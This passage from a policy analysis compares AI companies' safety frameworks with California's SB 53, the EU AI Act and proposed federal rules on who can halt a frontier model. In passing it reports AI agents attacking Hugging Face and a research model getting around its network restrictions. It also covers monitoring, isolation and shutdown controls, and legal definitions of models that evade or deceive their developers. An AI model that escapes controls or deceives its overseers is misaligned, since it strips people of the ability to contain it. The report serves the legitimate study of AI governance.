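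When OpenAI introduced this framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that adjusting its requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own protections stronger. The public announcement is useful because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had relaxed a rule, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the other conditions.

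Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical levels that it had mostly defined in 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late November. When it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September, it still referred readers to the 2025 revision. On 5 November it gave a second model the same rating, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports, and released it to a small group of vetted customers.

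OpenAI did publish a description of its procedures on 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the main protection is isolation. During internal deployment, the model may have access to the web, company messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on live monitoring. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by customers.

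According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI now keeps the training environments of its frontier models off the live internet and can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed, and accepts that they will slow releases.

Rules that apply mainly at release can miss dangers that arise earlier, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Reviews at each stage address this weakness, but they still need thresholds, because a reviewer has to know what result would keep a model from the next stage. OpenAI has not yet published that for the models it is now building.

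### How the frameworks score

Shortly before version 3 appeared, SaferAI scored the written commitments of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

Those scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. It comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the assessment, so the scores measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's idea of good risk management. Stelling and colleagues also judged companies by their documents, so a company that does more than it writes down gets too low a score. It is fairer to compare companies with what others have already promised. A company that matched the group's best commitment on each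 criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Stelling and colleagues expect a company to state how much risk it will tolerate, then use a risk model to show that an AI system with a given test result and given safeguards stays below that limit. Every company scored under 25% on defining its tolerance, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the companies may be unable to show that their thresholds are set at the right level. A company can meet such a threshold without anyone knowing how much risk remains.

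They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that several companies measured their risk against their competitors', which could let all their standards fall together. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can see what it removed.

### Companies as judges of their own thresholds

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of two that its automated-research threshold requires. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Whether the threshold's duties applied could therefore depend on a gap of 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Anthropic's judgement was defensible, since most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. But readers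 of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

Outside review only partly solves this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The policy requires a full outside review when a model is highly capable and the public report is significantly redacted, but Anthropic's leaders or governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of all or part of a report, though that review may be private.

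Anthropic may also notice a significant acceleration too late. Zinner compares successive versions of one paragraph in the company's stock-market prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify such an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

### Rules written in advance and judgement at the time

Advocates of thresholds argue that a company makes better decisions before it knows what it will have to give up. The ASL-3 safeguards are good evidence for this. Anthropic says the policy made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it built better filters as a result. OpenAI had already defined its Critical level, so staff had a reason to restrict work on Astra as soon as they could no longer rule that level out.

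Anthropic's record is much worse on rules that might have stopped development. It downgraded self-replication, removed the entry-level researcher threshold and withdrew the promise to pause, in each case before the rule had halted anything. It gave reasons, and some of the old rules were badly designed. But if a company can rewrite a rule when following it is about to become difficult, the rule offers little more protection than the company's judgement at the time.

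Some of the clearest interruptions have come from companies using their own judgement. After a research model got around its network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. No capability threshold triggered that pause, and none appears to have required Anthropic's six-week delay. But both were short, and each company decided for itself when it was ready to continue. Neither case shows that a company relying on judgement would keep to a year-long pause while a competitor was catching up.

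Advance thresholds have therefore bound companies better than judgement has where the safeguards were affordable and the company could build them alone. For anything more expensive, the procedure for changing a rule matters as much as the rule. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A better procedure would let the company tighten a rule immediately but require six months' public notice before it weakened one, and would not let it weaken rules for models already in training. Under the notice requirement, Anthropic would have had to announce in August 2025 that it was ending its pause promise in February 2026. The notice period would also delay correcting a threshold set too low, and a company that adopted it voluntarily could still repeal it.

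## Laws and bills that turn warnings into government action

A company can change the capability thresholds it sets for itself, which it could not do if they were set by law. California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, but that law leaves the thresholds to companies, and New York and Illinois have largely followed its approach. Several proposals from autumn 2026 would give governments a larger role in setting thresholds or stopping models.

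A legal trigger can bring a developer under the law, require someone to report, or allow the state to stop a model. Each requires different evidence. Developers need to know before they start training whether a law covers them, so coverage has to depend on something they can work out by then. A duty to report can rest on suspicion, because a false alarm does little harm. An order to stop a model takes it away from every user, including those who depend on it, so officials need much stronger evidence.

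### Why coverage depends on compute and revenue

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Most of its duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares two other rules based on training operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a former US executive order required reports starting at 10^26.

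Compute is a practical way to decide which developers a law covers. SB 53 requires a yearly review of whom it covers, and reviewers must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Compute does fairly well on all of these criteria, while a capability test does badly because nobody can run it until the model exists and the result depends on elicitation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. That suits a research report, but a company planning a training run could not tell from such a definition whether a law would cover it.

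The main objection to compute thresholds is that the same compute yields more capability every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, a developer can match today's 10^26-operation model with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The second of these models would be as capable as today's, but it would fall outside California's law and only just above Europe's threshold. According to an October 2025 Carnegie Endowment article, DeepSeek's latest models already fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models.

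Compute also does not indicate what a model is used for. In an example from Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a small model that helps design malicious software would deserve scrutiny, while a larger one used only for business analytics might not.

The revenue threshold spares small firms paperwork, but revenue is an even weaker sign of danger. A start-up with billions in investment and few customers could train a frontier model and avoid most of SB 53's duties. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Anthropic's proposed federal rules would close this gap by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

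*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group the governor convened, recommends using compute as an easy first filter and then looking at other factors, such as an initial assessment of risk. This is the best use for compute. Lawmakers can use a compute threshold to decide who has to run the tests, as long as they lower it when efficient models start to fall below it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits on development that could rest partly on a different measure, perplexity (Do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Developers can track perplexity during training, and it reflects better algorithms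 as well as more compute. But it varies with the text used to measure it, and Pachocki has not specified a limit.

### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of these ways:

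- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors also use the law's numbers to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. But the numbers are an incomplete risk threshold because the law does not specify how likely the harm must be before the risk is "material".

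SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, a condition Karnofsky's cyber tripwires don't have. An attack in which an intelligence service closely directs the model's work therefore seems to fall outside the law's definition, however much damage it does.

The law is better drafted on marginal risk. It excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind the law regulates). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model adds little danger. This removes one version of the excuse that a competitor would have released the capability anyway.

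The law leaves large developers to set their own capability thresholds. Each must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards when a model reaches them. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers merged an earlier definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The final text does not prevent a company from choosing a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach for years.

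A company must follow the framework it publishes. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million cutoff and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a threshold soon after an unfavorable test result and justify the change afterwards, although it must not make misleading statements about the risk.

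### Reports that come after the harm

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Most of the incidents on the list involve actual harm, either death or injury resulting from theft of weights or loss of control, or the harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so any duty to report it under SB 53 would probably have depended on this narrow exception. The Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers deliberately limited some categories of incident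 to those that cause harm.

A worrying test result reaches the state more slowly than an incident, because it does not count as one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

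Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement of SB 53 will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on critical safety risks, and in September 2026 California enacted laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Those laws should give officials better sources than press reports, but they set no threshold for judging what the auditors find.

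### The evidence dilemma

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues defend California's approach as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for good evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices, which lawmakers can use to write later laws.

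One of Singer's co-authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the reporting system, and another has joined Anthropic, so the group is not a neutral observer of the law. They still consider the law unfinished and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that officials get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

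A legislature that had set a threshold score on virology exam questions in 2024 would have chosen a test that models soon passed, although passing it did not establish how much they help novices in a laboratory. A law that requires companies to disclose their tests can keep up with such changes more easily than one that prescribes which tests to run.

Despite the dilemma, reports should not wait until someone has been hurt. Near misses and ambiguous test results are the evidence that lawmakers lack, and reporting them doesn't restrict any model. Lawmakers also need this evidence quickly. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, a year after the law took effect. A capability that doubles every four months would grow eightfold in that year, before legislators had begun to draft a response.

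### Europe, New York and Illinois

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample framework for companies that follow the Code, lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A later version describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm, for example to public health and safety. The European list is broader than California's, which leaves out manipulation and most human-directed cyberattacks.

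Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond those four. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes a structured process in which companies list risks and consider the possible sources of each, including the model's capabilities.

As in California, companies choose the levels themselves, but the Code requires more of them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk, justify them, and explain how the thresholds guide decisions. METR's sample does this with tiers, and a risk belongs in the unacceptable tier if it would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. A model can reach this tier without being banned, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) says its developer must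 apply safeguards that keep the remaining risk acceptable throughout the model's life.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California. If the developer refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

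New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are closer to California's SB 53, which Singer and colleagues say inspired similar frameworks in both states. If three large states ask for similar documents, that may amount to a national standard in practice, but none of the documents would contain a threshold that all the companies share.

### Who would be able to stop a model

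The autumn proposals differ most over who has to prove what. None of them was law by the end of November 2026.

Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review large developers and their models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and close danger that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

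Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before it could halt a model, and that no other federal agency could halt one independently. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Anthropic's draft borrows its thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from SB 53, the California law that uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for. Under the draft, the government would have to show that harm on that scale was imminent before it could stop anything. A capability test can't show that an attack is imminent, because that depends on who is planning one.

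There is still a good argument for involving a judge, because a court would make it harder for an administration to use the power to shut down models against a company it disliked. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, from July 2026, describes the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 about a month earlier as proof that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. But in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for an agency modelled on the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the company told Politico that the bill represents the framework it has promoted since June.

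California's proposals, published on 18 November, would give the state more direct power. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards, that independent bodies test models throughout training and deployment, and that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters, the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would have to show in advance that they can shut their models down, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

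Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he wants real shutdown authority in California law. SB 1047 contained a shutdown requirement, but the state then avoided the idea for two years. Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms* noted that the 2025 expert report left it out. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

California's advisers also want the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, but they don't propose a numerical limit. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure is easier to audit than a forecast of faster progress, but it is an imperfect measure because the same computing power could produce routine code or a major advance.

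Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would put the burden of proof on developers. Under her framework, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them.

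A committee aide told Roll Call that tests on biological or nuclear weapons might need government experts in national security, while outside firms could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Cantwell's framework would require developers to give testers the access they need and to report incidents that involve dangerous cyber capabilities or the failure of critical safeguards (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). She has published principles but no bill text, and the penalties are undecided. But Democrats won the November midterm elections, so she could chair the committee again.

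*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* comes closest to setting a public capability threshold. The 2026 proposal would have NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a common hazard scale within six months. Each level would require its own safeguards, and examiners based inside the companies would check them. The proposal bases this system on how the United States classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

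Six months is ambitious because experts who see the same AI test scores can disagree widely about the danger, whereas a nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. As a more modest first step, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) translates the companies' existing wording on cyber risk, biological risk and automated research into common minimum levels, each with a shared measurement method and a list of the evidence an auditor would need. A company could still be stricter than the minimum, but it could no longer meet its threshold by choosing an easier test.

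All of these systems depend on evaluators who can report bad results without losing work. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly, provided the pay did not depend on the result, but evaluators would still want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. California's advisers suggest that the state might assign evaluators itself, which would address the problem more directly.

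### One test result under each set of rules

Suppose an outside evaluator tests an unreleased model from a large American developer that also sells in Europe, and says the model may greatly help novices work towards a biological weapon. The evaluator's best estimate is that the model triples novices' success rate on difficult laboratory steps, but the trial was small and the data are also consistent with no effect. Nobody is known to be planning an attack, and the company thinks the model is below its own threshold.

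| Rules | Status | What would follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | The company follows its framework and summarises the result when it releases the model. If it uses the model internally, a summary may reach the state within about three months. | The company; the Attorney General can sue if it breaks its framework or misleads the public |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Law; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | Broadly the same approach as in California | Mainly the company |
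| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding Act, voluntary Code | The company compares the result with its risk tier and must show that the remaining risk is acceptable | The company at first; the Commission can intervene |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposed | The evaluator reports within 72 hours only if it considers the danger imminent | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| California's recommendations | Proposed | The model must meet a state standard; a shutdown order would need an emergency | The state, with independent evaluators |
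| Cantwell's framework | Proposed | The model stays unreleased unless an audit confirms that it meets the federal standard | NIST sets the standard and auditors apply it |
| Common hazard scale | Proposed | Examiners check that the company has the safeguards for the model's hazard level | Federal agencies set the levels and examiners enforce them |

Under SB 53, the company could release the model the next day if its own framework allowed it, while the same result could keep the model off the market under Cantwell's framework, depending on how NIST wrote the standard. The difference comes mostly from who has the burden of proof, because the evidence is inconclusive and whichever side has to prove its case is likely to lose. Anthropic's draft puts that burden on the government, which would struggle to show an imminent danger from one small trial.

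A temporary hold would suit this kind of evidence better than either outcome. The law could require evaluators to report within 72 hours any result that might cross a published threshold, and let a government agency delay release for 30 days while its own experts examine the model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers voluntarily submit models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release. A month is too short for another laboratory trial, but long enough to repeat tests of written plans and check whether safeguards work.

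The hold would matter most for models with public weights. Casper expects the most serious incidents to come from these models and from closed ones with poor safeguards. A shutdown order can stop a company from running its own model but can't retrieve weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so for an open model it would work only in the weeks before release.
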